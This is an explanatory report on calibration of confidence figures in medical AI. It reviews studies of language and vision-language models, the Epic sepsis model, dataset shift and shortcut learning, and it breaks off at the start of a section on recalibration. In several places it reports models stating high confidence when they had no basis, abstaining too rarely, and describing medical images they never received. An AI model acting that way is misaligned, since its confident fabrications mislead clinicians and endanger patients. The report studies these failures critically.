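Somewhat newer models gave more informative figures for skin conditions. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (Dolphin and Knowles, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview on 318 cases with photographs taken by the patients. Each model gave up to three diagnoses per case and rated its confidence in each from 1 to 5. A diagnosis counted as right if at least one of three dermatologists had listed it. Among diagnoses rated 5, 67 percent of Gemini's and 47 percent of GPT-4o-mini's were right, with Claude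 in between. Diagnoses with lower ratings agreed with the dermatologists less often.

However, the models gave nearly the same rating to their first-choice diagnosis in every case. Each model's average rating was between 4.1 and 4.2, with a standard deviation of at most 0.5. The correlation between these ratings and the dermatologists' own confidence in the same cases was 0.05 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.08 for Gemini and 0.18 for Claude, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. A clinic that sent a dermatologist only the cases with low ratings would miss many of those that dermatologists find difficult.

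A case that is hard for a dermatologist may be easy for a model, so the low correlations do not prove that the ratings fail to track the models' own mistakes. The dermatologists are also an uncertain standard, because in 78 harder-than-average cases, one dermatologist's first choice matched the leading diagnosis of the other two only 29 percent of the time. The lack of variation in the ratings is the stronger finding, because a rating that hardly changes cannot separate easy cases from hard ones, however difficulty is measured.

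### Missing answers and missing images

A useful confidence figure should fall when a system has no good basis for an answer. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. The researchers first asked five models to answer the original questions and give a confidence figure with each answer. They then replaced the right option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" and asked again.

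| Model | Accuracy, ordinary questions | Average confidence | ECE | Abstention rate, right option removed | Average confidence, right option removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% | 81% | 0.040 | 19% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 91% | 0.119 | 38% | 86% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71% | 90% | 0.193 | 37% | 87% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75% | 91% | 0.171 | 16% | 97% |
| Mistral 7B | 50% | 99% | 0.489 | 24% | 99.8% |

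GPT-5 was well calibrated on the ordinary questions, and if anything slightly underconfident. When the correct option was removed, it chose a wrong one 81 percent of the time. But its confidence also fell, so only 19 percent of its responses were wrong answers given with more than 80 percent confidence, compared with 43 percent for GPT-4o. GPT-5 abstained less often than GPT-4o, but its confidence figures were more useful for spotting mistakes.

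The experiment removed only the right option from the questions and kept all of their original details, so it is less like missing clinical information than its title suggests. A student might also pick the closest remaining option, since "insufficient information" does not accurately describe the problem.

In another part of the study, the researchers added warnings that clinical details might be incomplete or ambiguous. The models' confidence barely changed, but neither did their accuracy, because the questions were the same. Tahermazandarani and colleagues treat the steady confidence as a failure. However, GPT-5 kept its confidence at about 80 percent while answering 82 to 84 percent of the questions correctly, as a calibrated model should.

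Removing the mammogram is a cleaner test, because nobody can grade one without seeing it. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports how several models responded to a blank image, an unrelated photograph or no image when they could choose an option meaning "none of the above". When asked for a BI-RADS category, the standard grade of how suspicious a mammogram looks, the InternVL and Qwen models chose that option 75 to 100 percent of the time. Lingshu, a medical model, abstained only for the unrelated photograph. MedGemma, Google's open medical model, never abstained on the BI-RADS question and abstained at most 25 percent of the time on breast density.

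*Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) reports a similar problem in psychiatric cases that supply information in stages. Frontier models had the highest diagnostic accuracy but still abstained too rarely when information was incomplete, and their premature diagnoses were less accurate than those they made with enough information. Changing the prompt mostly replaced premature diagnoses with unnecessary abstentions.

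*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, JAMA Network Open, 2026) found that models are much better at naming a final diagnosis than at listing the possibilities early on. The study tested 21 models on 29 cases, each of which moves from a differential diagnosis (the list of diseases that could explain the symptoms) through tests to a final diagnosis and treatment. A response failed unless it included every right option and no wrong one. Failure rates often exceeded 80 percent for the differential diagnosis and were lowest for the final diagnosis.

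Summaries of the study give different numbers for final diagnoses. Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the research, says all the models were right more than 90 percent of the time when they had all the relevant information. Peter Attia, a physician who writes about medical research, puts accuracy at about 85 to 95 percent and the failure rate at under 40 percent. These figures are compatible because a partly correct response earns some credit towards accuracy but still counts as a failure.

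All-or-nothing marking penalizes long lists especially heavily, so it exaggerates the weakness in differential diagnosis. With partial credit, the gap is still about 21 percentage points in the study's statistical model. Rao and colleagues also left optional reasoning settings off, which may have lowered some models' scores.

The study did not assess confidence figures, but its findings affect how a doctor should read them. A figure usually applies to one diagnosis, and a model that settled on that diagnosis too early may have neglected the alternatives. Newer models still have trouble with the full process. In *KlinikeBench* (2026), Claude Opus 5 gave the right diagnosis in 90.7 percent of cases but met the strict standard for the whole assessment in only 29.4 percent. It asked most of the essential questions but completed only 44 percent of the required actions.

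### Why language models state high confidence

One likely cause is the way developers score their models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, which is more than "I don't know" earns. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that such training and testing reward models for guessing when they are uncertain.

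They propose telling models to answer only above a stated level of confidence, t, and setting the penalty for a wrong answer to match:

penalty = t / (1 − t)

At this penalty, a guess with probability t of being right scores zero on average, the same as an abstention. RadLE deducts as much for a wrong answer as it awards for a right one, which corresponds to a t of 50 percent. To discourage answers below 97 percent confidence, a benchmark would have to deduct about 32 times as much for a wrong answer as it awards for a right one.

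This argument explains guessing better than it explains inflated confidence figures. A benchmark that counts only right answers does not score the confidence figure, so stating 97 percent instead of 60 does not change a model's result. Tahermazandarani and colleagues suggest that the training examples also matter, because most of them have a right answer and few teach a model to abstain or express uncertainty. This is plausible, but their experiment did not test it.

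A model's stated confidence can also differ from other signs of its uncertainty. Kumaran and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, showed that a model can have an internal confidence signal and use it when writing a figure. In medicine, it matters which signal is the most reliable.

### Token probabilities, agreement and verbalised confidence

Token probabilities are the probabilities a model computes for each possible next piece of text, or token. Dolphin and Knowles cite earlier research that found them reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, where a single letter can represent the whole answer.

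Confidence figures are harder to interpret when the model writes out a diagnosis. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that wrongly diagnosed "anticholinergic toxicity", a kind of drug poisoning. The model was very uncertain about the first of the phrase's five tokens, "Ant", but after writing it, gave the rest very high probabilities. The average probability across all five tokens was 0.754, which looks fairly confident.

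Averaging the token probabilities in a diagnosis can inflate its confidence figure. If the first of five tokens has a probability of 0.2 and the other four have 0.95 each, the average is 0.80, but the probability of the whole phrase is 0.2 × 0.95⁴, or about 0.16. Multiplying the probabilities avoids this inflation, but long disease names then tend to get lower figures than short ones, and synonyms split the probability between them.

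Measuring confidence by how often repeated answers agree avoids the problem of wording, if the software recognises synonyms. However, a model can make the same mistake every time. Ren and colleagues describe a patient whose only known symptom is a fever. Flu, a cold and pneumonia are all possible, but a model that leans towards common diseases may answer "flu" almost every time. The high agreement then reflects the model's tendency rather than the strength of the evidence.

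Verbalised confidence does not depend directly on either calculation, and the model can in principle take into account whether it has enough information. But it may instead write a customary number, as Gemini 1.5 Pro did with its 90s.

Ren and colleagues compared 27 methods of these three kinds on 583 cases, using Llama 3.1 and, where the method allowed it, GPT-4.1. They revealed each case in six stages, from 1 to 100 percent of the information. Asking the model for a figure from 0 to 100 gave the most consistent results, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.99 between average confidence and accuracy across three datasets. For Llama, a method using token probabilities reached a correlation of 0.98 on cases from medical licensing exams, but only 0.51 and 0.43 on two sets of conversations between doctors and patients.

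Each of those correlations uses only six points, one per stage, so it shows only that average confidence rises as the model gets more information, not that a right diagnosis gets a higher figure than a wrong one. In direct tests of whether right diagnoses get higher figures, verbalised confidence did best on the two sets of conversations but poorly on the exam cases, where agreement did best.

The other studies do not settle whether agreement or verbalised confidence is more reliable. Byun and colleagues found that agreement was better calibrated overall on medical images, but which measure better separated right answers from wrong ones depended on the model. On open questions, agreement had the higher AUROC for the 8-billion-parameter InternVL3 (0.76, against 0.61 for verbalised confidence), while verbalised confidence had the higher AUROC for the Qwen3-VL model of the same size (0.71, against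 0.64 for agreement).

Tahermazandarani and colleagues compared verbalised confidence with token probabilities after removing the correct answer option. Llama 3's verbalised confidence averaged 97 percent, but its token probabilities averaged 28 percent, much closer to the 16 percent of cases in which it correctly abstained. GPT-4o's two averages were close, at 86 and 88 percent respectively, but both were more than twice its 38 percent success rate.

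A doctor using a commercial chatbot often cannot choose between the three kinds of confidence figure. The GPT-5 interface that Tahermazandarani and colleagues used did not provide token probabilities, and generating 20 answers to every question takes time and money. Verbalised confidence is the easiest to obtain, so a hospital that uses it needs to check that particular model on the kinds of cases the hospital sees.

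### Systems with better results

Purpose-built models can be well calibrated, at least on patients similar to those in their training data. Haupt and colleagues tested a conventional image network on the same wrist X-rays that the three general models did poorly on, and found it broadly calibrated. They had trained it on X-rays of other children from the same collection. It classified 82 percent of the children correctly and had an AUROC of 0.905. But half of the children in the test had a fracture, so its confidence figures would be too high in an emergency department where fractures are less common, unless someone adjusted them.

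A low rate of confident errors can also be misleading, because the model may rarely be confident. *RadRef* (2026) counts a model as confident about a finding when it gives a probability of at least 75 percent or at most 25 percent. RadVLM-7B had no confident false negatives and the best discrimination of four medical models (AUROC 0.88), but it was confident about only 6.5 percent of the findings. MedGemma-27B was confident about 55 percent, with a confident false-negative rate of 17.5 percent. RadVLM's intermediate probabilities prevent some errors, but they leave a radiologist without a definite answer in most cases.

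Some recent general models also have fairly low calibration errors. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a general test of language models, GPT-5 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.067 and Claude Opus 4.6 had 0.069, compared with 0.198 for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models are not always better calibrated, however. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had an ECE of 0.344. A human tester had the lowest ECE overall.

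Models can also be good at recognising when not to act if the task is clear. *World Feedback for Clinical Agents* (2026) tested AI agents on tasks in patient records, such as deciding whether a patient needs potassium or a follow-up scan. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 93.3 percent of tasks where the right decision was to do nothing and 77.3 percent of those that required an action. This is evidence against a general bias towards acting. But a model that can tell when a patient needs no potassium may still fail to recognise that its own diagnosis is uncertain.

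Clinicians are also an imperfect standard. *80% confidence, only 37% success* (Gueta, 2026), an article on the Israeli news site ynet, reports on a study by the University of Haifa, the Technion and Rambam hospital. On difficult X-rays, the professionals' accuracy fell to about 37 percent while their confidence remained very high. The RadLE panel outperformed every model but still earned less than half of the available points.

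### Superseded models

Developers have already replaced most of the general models in these studies. *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis* (November 2026) uses GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon to represent the current frontier. The three general models in the wrist study date from 2024. Dolphin and Knowles deliberately tested cheaper models and describe their results as a floor on what AI can do. RadLE 2.0 is more recent, but its leading models, including Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Pro, also have successors.

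Newer models are more accurate. In *KlinikeBench*, GPT-4o gave the right diagnosis in 66 percent of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 87 percent. Progress on confidence is less consistent. The Decoder reports that Meta nearly halved Muse Spark 1.1's rate of false statements, because the model declines to answer more often. By contrast, xAI's Grok 4.5 makes more false statements than its predecessor, even though it has more knowledge.

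Rising accuracy can also improve calibration without making the figures more useful. If a successor to Gemini 1.5 Pro were right 90 percent of the time and still answered "90" for every image, its figures would be calibrated but no more informative than before.

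## Why can a figure that passed its tests be wrong for the next patient?

A model is built, and its confidence figures are tested, on patients from particular hospitals. The next patient may differ from them or be examined with different equipment, which researchers call dataset shift. A figure can also be wrong because the model relies on a shortcut, a feature that occurs alongside the disease in the data but is not a sign of it. Shortcuts are harder to notice than dataset shift because the test data usually contain them too.

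### A change in prevalence

The simplest kind of dataset shift is a change in prevalence. Bayes' rule shows how far this can move a confidence figure:

odds of disease given the result = odds of disease beforehand × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the result is in patients with the disease than in patients without it. Suppose a program is calibrated in a specialist clinic where 30 percent of patients have the disease. Before the program gives a result, a patient's odds of having the disease are 30 to 70, or 0.43. A correct figure of 97 percent means the odds are now 97 to 3, or 32.3. Dividing 32.3 by 0.43 gives a likelihood ratio of about 75.

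In a general hospital where 3 percent of patients are ill, the odds of illness before the image is read are 3 to 97, or 0.031. Multiplying by 75 gives odds of 2.3, or a probability of 70 percent. Where 0.3 percent of patients are ill, the same calculation gives 18.5 percent. The program displays 97 percent in all three places because neither the image nor the network has changed.

| Figure displayed | True chance where 30% are ill | Where 3% are ill | Where 0.3% are ill |
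|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 97% | 70% | 18.5% |
| 80% | 80% | 22% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 50% | 6.7% | 0.7% |

When prevalence rises, the program's figures are too low instead. A program calibrated where 3 percent of patients are ill will give 3 percent to a patient whose image carries no information. In a specialist clinic where 30 percent of patients are ill, that patient has a 30 percent chance of being ill.

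Adjusting the figures for local prevalence assumes, as the earlier screening example did, that ill and healthy patients look the same in each place. Klontzas and colleagues describe sensitivity and specificity as independent of prevalence, but the kind of patient often changes with prevalence. A specialist clinic may see larger tumours than a screening programme, and its patients without cancer may have other conditions that resemble it. The adjustment would then fix only part of the error.

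### Scanners, records and test orders

A model can also perform worse when the equipment changes. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 5,478 prostate MRI examinations from 13 European centres. Models trained on images from one manufacturer or protocol lost 0.05 of AUROC on average when tested on images from another. CT models are similarly sensitive to the radiation dose, the timing of the contrast agent and how the scanner reconstructs the image.

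A loss of 0.05 in AUROC can accompany large errors in the confidence figures themselves, which AUROC does not measure. If images from a new scanner raised a network's raw output by 2 for every patient, the AUROC would stay the same, but a patient's figure of 82 percent on the old scanner would be 97 percent on the new one.

Models that use patient records depend on how a hospital keeps those records. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) examines a model that predicts the risk of dying from pneumonia. In its data, a 0 for heart rate meant that nobody had measured it or that staff had assumed it was normal, and 91 percent of the patients had a 0. A 0 for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, meant the same thing. The model gave patients without that test a lower risk, probably because doctors tend not to order it for people who look healthy.

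This information is useful as long as doctors keep the same habits. If a hospital began to test everyone, healthy patients would no longer have the 0 that had lowered their estimated risk, so their figures could change even though they were no sicker than before.

### The Epic sepsis model

In sepsis, the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American maker of electronic health records, released a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

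In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published an independent test of the Epic Sepsis Model, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. It covered 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospital stays, 7 percent of which involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63, much lower than Epic had reported, and its calibration was poor. The model missed two thirds of the sepsis patients and often raised false alarms, according to Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

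Epic disputed the findings. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of sepsis, based on billing codes. He considered that definition imprecise and of little clinical meaning. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUROCs from tests elsewhere that range from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

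Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It replaced the regression formula with a large set of decision trees and allowed each hospital to retrain the model on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 hospital encounters in four American health systems, each of which had retrained it. It did better than the first version at every site, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations still had the old one.

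A score still meant different things at different hospitals. Wong and colleagues looked for the alert threshold that would catch 60 percent of sepsis cases at each hospital.

| Health system | Sepsis prevalence | Score that catches 60% of cases | Specificity | Share of alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 88% | 26% |
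| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 35 | 96% | 20% |

MetroHealth had the lowest prevalence, but a larger share of its alerts were right than in Michigan, so prevalence does not explain the last column. An alert at MetroHealth had a likelihood ratio of about 15, compared with about 3.5 in Michigan. If Michigan's alerts had been as informative as MetroHealth's, about 39 percent of them would have been right.

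Wong and colleagues suggest that the patients differed. Sepsis that begins in hospital is harder to predict than sepsis already present on arrival, and Michigan and Oregon contributed only specialist referral centres. Hospital routines may also matter. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if no blood count is available. Excluding patients for this reason removed 9.8 percent of the sepsis cases at Emory and 30.1 percent in Michigan, so the model had no reliable score for those patients before their sepsis began.

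Doctors' reactions to alerts can also distort a test. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if the patient showed signs of organ damage and doctors had taken a culture and given antibiotics. An alert might prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics, which would make the alert look correct. The overall rate of sepsis did not change after the hospitals introduced the new version, so this effect was probably small.

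Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided this problem by running the second version on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham without showing clinicians the scores. They compared the same scores with three standard definitions of sepsis. Depending on the definition, prevalence was 2.9, 2.0 or 1.2 percent, and the AUROC was 0.89, 0.85 or 0.94. The model's measured performance therefore depends on which definition a hospital uses, even when the model and the patients are the same.

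They also warn that a score of 60 did not mean a 60 percent risk. By the definition used to train the model, 11 percent of the patients flagged at a cut-off of 9 had sepsis. The calibration error for that definition was 0.05, which is not low for such a rare outcome, because a program that gave everyone a score of 0 would have had an error of 0.029 by the usual formula.

How well the model ranked patients by risk also depended on which patients the researchers included. The AUROC was 0.89 for all encounters, but 0.75 for patients whom doctors admitted from the emergency department. Most of the other encounters were emergency visits after which the patient went home, and these are easier to recognise as low-risk. A hospital that used the score only for admitted patients should therefore expect an AUROC below 0.89.

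Dutta and colleagues found no decline in performance during their study, which is some evidence of short-term stability. But the study lasted less than six months, which is too short to reveal the effects of a new record system or a gradual change in treatment.

### A calibrated shortcut

The first Epic model used antibiotic orders as one of its predictors. This can improve the score's measured accuracy, since patients with sepsis usually receive antibiotics. But a doctor who orders them already suspects an infection, so a score that rises in response reflects the doctor's own diagnosis and comes too late to help much.

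X-rays can contain such traces too. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax by putting a tube, called a chest drain, through the chest wall to let the air out. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 X-rays, 100 show a pneumothorax, and 90 of those show a drain already in place. Three of the other 900 show a drain.

Suppose a model has learned to recognise only drains. Of the 93 patients whose X-rays show a drain, 90 have a pneumothorax, so the model gives all 93 a figure of 97 percent. Of the 907 patients without a drain, 10 have a pneumothorax, so it gives all 907 a figure of 1 percent.

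This model does well on all the tests described so far. Its calibration is perfect apart from rounding, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0. It classifies 98.7 percent of the X-rays correctly and has an AUROC of 0.95. Its scaled Brier score is 0.86, where 1 is perfect.

In an emergency department, patients with an undiagnosed pneumothorax do not have a drain yet. The model would give each of them a 1 percent probability of pneumothorax, which means 99 percent confidence that there is none. Of the 920 emergency patients in Mardin, 65 had a pneumothorax, and the model would have missed all 65 if none of them had a drain.

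A calibration test cannot detect the problem if the test data contain the same shortcut. In these data, 97 percent of patients with a drain do have a pneumothorax, and a larger sample from the same source would only make that estimate more precise.

The checker has to test discrimination separately in patients with and without drains. Among patients without a drain, the model gives the ill and the healthy the same figure, so its AUROC is 0.5 and its sensitivity is zero. Even testing calibration separately in each group would miss this, because the figures match the rate of illness in both.

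### Chest drains in a real dataset

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) reports a milder version of this shortcut. It examines a network trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. A radiologist reviewing the network's errors noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no chest drain, and then labelled the test images for drains.

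The network's AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, which matched published results. It was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Since 80 percent of the pneumothoraces in the test set had a drain, the overall result mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated.

An AUROC of 0.77 is still well above chance, so the network had learned something about the disease itself. A partial shortcut like this is harder to detect than the imaginary one because the model gets some untreated cases right and its errors look like ordinary misses.

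### Asthma and pneumonia

A shortcut can also come from the treatment patients received. In the 1990s, American researchers built models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One method produced readable rules, one of which was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

Caruana and colleagues explain that hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A figure based on this pattern could be perfectly calibrated as a forecast of deaths under the usual care. But a hospital that used it to decide who needed that care would send home patients whose risk was low only because they would normally get it.

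The researchers had also trained neural networks, which were more accurate. On one dataset their AUROC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. The researchers decided against using the networks on patients because the rule-based system had learned the asthma pattern, so the networks had presumably learned it too, along with other patterns that nobody could identify.

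Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, and trained a model that adds up separate, visible contributions from 46 features and a few pairs of features. The asthma pattern appeared again. The model also assigned a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps for the same reason. An expert can remove or redraw any of these contributions. The model was slightly more accurate than the alternatives tested, with an AUROC of 0.857 against 0.843 for logistic regression, but the study did not include a modern neural network.

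### COVID-19 X-rays

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups reported networks that could detect the disease on chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many of the groups had taken their positive and negative images from different sources, so a network could separate the two perfectly using any consistent difference between the sources, such as the lettering on the images.

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* describes how DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt networks that detect COVID-19 in X-rays and tested them on two datasets. The first combined 408 positive X-rays, mostly from figures in scientific papers, with 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. The second contained 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative images, all from the region of Valencia in Spain. Whichever dataset the networks were trained on, they did well on new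 images from it but lost half of their predictive performance on the other. This was true even of networks trained on the Spanish dataset, where the positive and negative images came from more similar sources.

The researchers then looked for the cause. Heat maps of the image regions that influenced the result often highlighted the edges of the picture and the letters marking the left or right side of the body. Swapping the letters between a positive and a negative image changed the predicted odds of COVID-19 accordingly, and by more than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbone region to the top of the picture also raised the odds, probably because patients in the two sources stood or lay differently.

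DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. They also cite an earlier finding that models can learn to detect pneumonia from differences in the text on X-rays. Ink could cause similar problems in dermatology, where doctors often draw on the skin around a suspicious mole before photographing it.

### Differences between men and women

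A shortcut can make a model less accurate for one group of patients than another. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) followed up reports that chest X-ray models detect pneumothorax less well in one sex than in the other. In both datasets it examined, chest drains were not equally common in men and women. Performance differed significantly between the sexes with the natural mix of drains, but not when the researchers balanced the data by drains.

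A hospital that had compared only men and women might have blamed anatomy or a lack of training images from one sex, but adding such images would not have stopped the model from relying on drains. An apparent gap can also arise without any fault in the model. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that groups may have different diseases, some of which are harder to see, so it compares demographic groups on the same mix of findings and correct answers.

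A network can use a patient's sex as a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can recognise sex from a chest X-ray, and that this ability carries over to other hospitals. If more men than women in a dataset have a disease, a network can raise its confidence figure for every man. Those figures could be calibrated on average without reflecting what is wrong with a particular man's lungs.

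### Answers without the image

Multimodal models accept text as well as images, so they can take a different shortcut and answer from the wording of the question. Some mammography models, as described earlier, will grade a blank image. To test how common such behaviour is, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026, *Mirage*) asked leading models 200 questions about images they had not supplied, such as what type of fracture an X-ray showed. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described the missing images without any sign of doubt more than 60 percent of the time on average. When the researchers added instructions typical of benchmark tests, the rate rose to 90 to 100 percent for most models.

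Gemini 3 Pro's most common diagnoses for images that did not exist included serious conditions such as heart attack and melanoma. If an upload fails without an error message, a doctor could get a confident report on an image the model never received.

Asadi and colleagues also ran six standard benchmarks without their images. Four leading models kept 70 to 80 percent of their normal accuracy on average. The researchers then trained a small text-only model on the questions and answers of a large chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat all the leading multimodal models and scored over 10 percent higher than radiologists on average. This is strong evidence that the benchmark is a poor test of reading X-rays, but it shows less about how the leading models reach their answers when they do have the image.

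To get a fairer comparison, the researchers removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image, which eliminated about three quarters of the questions in each of three benchmarks. On the remaining questions in a microscopy benchmark, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5 to 15.4 percent. Part of that fall comes from the method itself, because it keeps only questions that all three models got wrong without the image.

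A model's accuracy without the image depends on the model and the benchmark. On a set of pathology questions in *PathoJev* (2026), the larger model was right 95 percent of the time with the image and 86 percent without it. The smaller model was almost as accurate with the image but fell to 62 percent without it. In *MedQA-MM* (2026), a model given only the questions and answer options scored 54 percent, higher than several multimodal models scored with the images. By contrast, *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025) reports that accuracy on its CT and MRI questions dropped close to chance without the images. Without them, MedGemma-4B chose "no pathology seen" almost every time.

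Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) used a more direct test in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*. They kept each question the same but replaced the X-ray with one from another patient who had the opposite diagnosis. A model that uses the image properly should change its answer. The study covered eight systems and 2,548 yes-or-no questions.

LLaVA-Med, a medical model, answered "yes" to every question. Mistral Small 4 changed its answers about equally often whether the replacement X-ray had the same diagnosis or the opposite one. Three other multimodal models and a conventional image classifier did use the image, but they changed only 48 to 60 percent of their correct answers when the replacement had the opposite diagnosis.

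Lotfinia and colleagues blacked out the area that a radiologist had marked as showing the disease, and noted which correct answers changed. Qwen3-VL averaged 82 percent confidence in the answers that depended on the marked area and 94 percent in those that did not. The other systems that used the image showed the same pattern. This does not prove that the high figures came from shortcuts, since low-confidence answers are also easier to change. But a doctor could not take a high figure as a sign that the model had relied on the right part of the image.

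Some of the correct answers that stayed the same after the blacking-out were probably legitimate. When two radiologists did the same test, they changed only 38 and 13 percent of their correct answers. They could often infer the disease from the rest of the picture, and a marked box did not always cover all of the disease. The radiologists were still more accurate than the systems on the original images, at 86 and 82 percent compared with 50 to 73 percent.

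### How researchers look for shortcuts

The most familiar way to look for shortcuts is to test a model on data from other hospitals. This revealed the problem with the COVID-19 networks, but it misses any shortcut that also works at the other hospitals. Chest drains look much the same everywhere, so a model that relies on them will do well on any collection with many treated patients. DeGrave and colleagues make the same point about patient sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, both of which their networks could recognise in outside data.

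A model can perform poorly on outside data without having learned a shortcut. The Epic model's performance varied between hospitals partly because their patients differed. DeGrave and colleagues therefore tested other explanations for the drop in their models' performance. The drop remained when they used simpler networks, and when they counted only cases in which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 on the X-ray.

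Altering an image can show that a particular feature affects the result, as with the swapped letters. But the researcher has to suspect the feature first, and the alteration itself may change the model's answer. Lotfinia and colleagues checked for this by also blacking out an area of the same size elsewhere. Fewer answers changed, so the black rectangle alone did not explain the original effect.

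Removing the image is easy, but the results are hard to interpret. When Lotfinia and colleagues replaced the X-ray with random noise, the multimodal models that normally used the image said "no" whenever they answered a question about whether a finding was present, so their accuracy depended only on how often "no" was correct. The wording of the instruction also matters. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 scored lower when they told it the image was missing and asked it to guess, so a test with that instruction can underestimate how much the model gets from the text.

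Exchanging one patient's X-ray for another's avoids these problems, but the two images differ in more than the disease. A model that recognised only chest drains would usually pass the test, because reversing the diagnosis would also make the drain appear or disappear, and the model's answer would change.

Subgroup tests can catch such a model if someone has recorded the right feature. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had a radiologist label the types of fracture in a set of hip X-rays. The network, which had an AUROC of 0.994, found 98 percent of all fractures but only 90 percent of the subtle ones. Subgroup tests miss any group that nobody thought to label, and new treatments or devices can make a list of groups out of date. Reading through a model's errors, which revealed the chest drain problem, doesn't require a list, but the reader has to notice the pattern and may overlook one that affects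 only a few patients.

Software can search for the groups automatically. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues clustered the pneumothorax cases by the network's internal features. Drains appeared in 17 percent of the images in the cluster with many errors and 84 percent in the cluster with few. A person comparing the clusters would probably have spotted the difference. The same technique failed on a set of bone X-rays, where metal implants were about equally common in both clusters.

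*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests why clustering can fail. Training encourages a network to ignore irrelevant variation between images, so its internal features may not separate images by the quality that causes the errors. Programs that flag unusual images tend to miss slight changes in how a scanner produced the picture. Hospital records seldom describe such changes, so ordinary subgroup tests miss them too.

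Researchers can also test a dataset before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that each look for one cue, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can tell the COVID-19 images from the others, the dataset contains that shortcut. The method found both cues in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, and neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three could still contain shortcuts that the method didn't test for.

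The pneumonia researchers of the 1990s knew several ways to correct the networks' treatment of asthma, such as removing asthma from the data, but these would have left any other dangerous pattern in place. For instance, if pregnant women, like asthma patients, had received more intensive care, a network could have learned to associate pregnancy with a lower risk from pneumonia.

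## Can a confidence figure be corrected, or the system taught to hold back?

If a system's confidence figures are wrong in a consistent way, a hospital can correct them without retraining the system. The hospital can also let the system answer only when its confidence is high, and send the other cases to a clinician. Both approaches require past cases with known diagnoses and depend on future patients resembling those cases.

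### Recalibration

Recalibration replaces each confidence figure with one that better matches past results. The simplest method for neural networks is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues proposed in their 2017 paper. It divides the network's raw output, z, by a number T before the sigmoid function converts it:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

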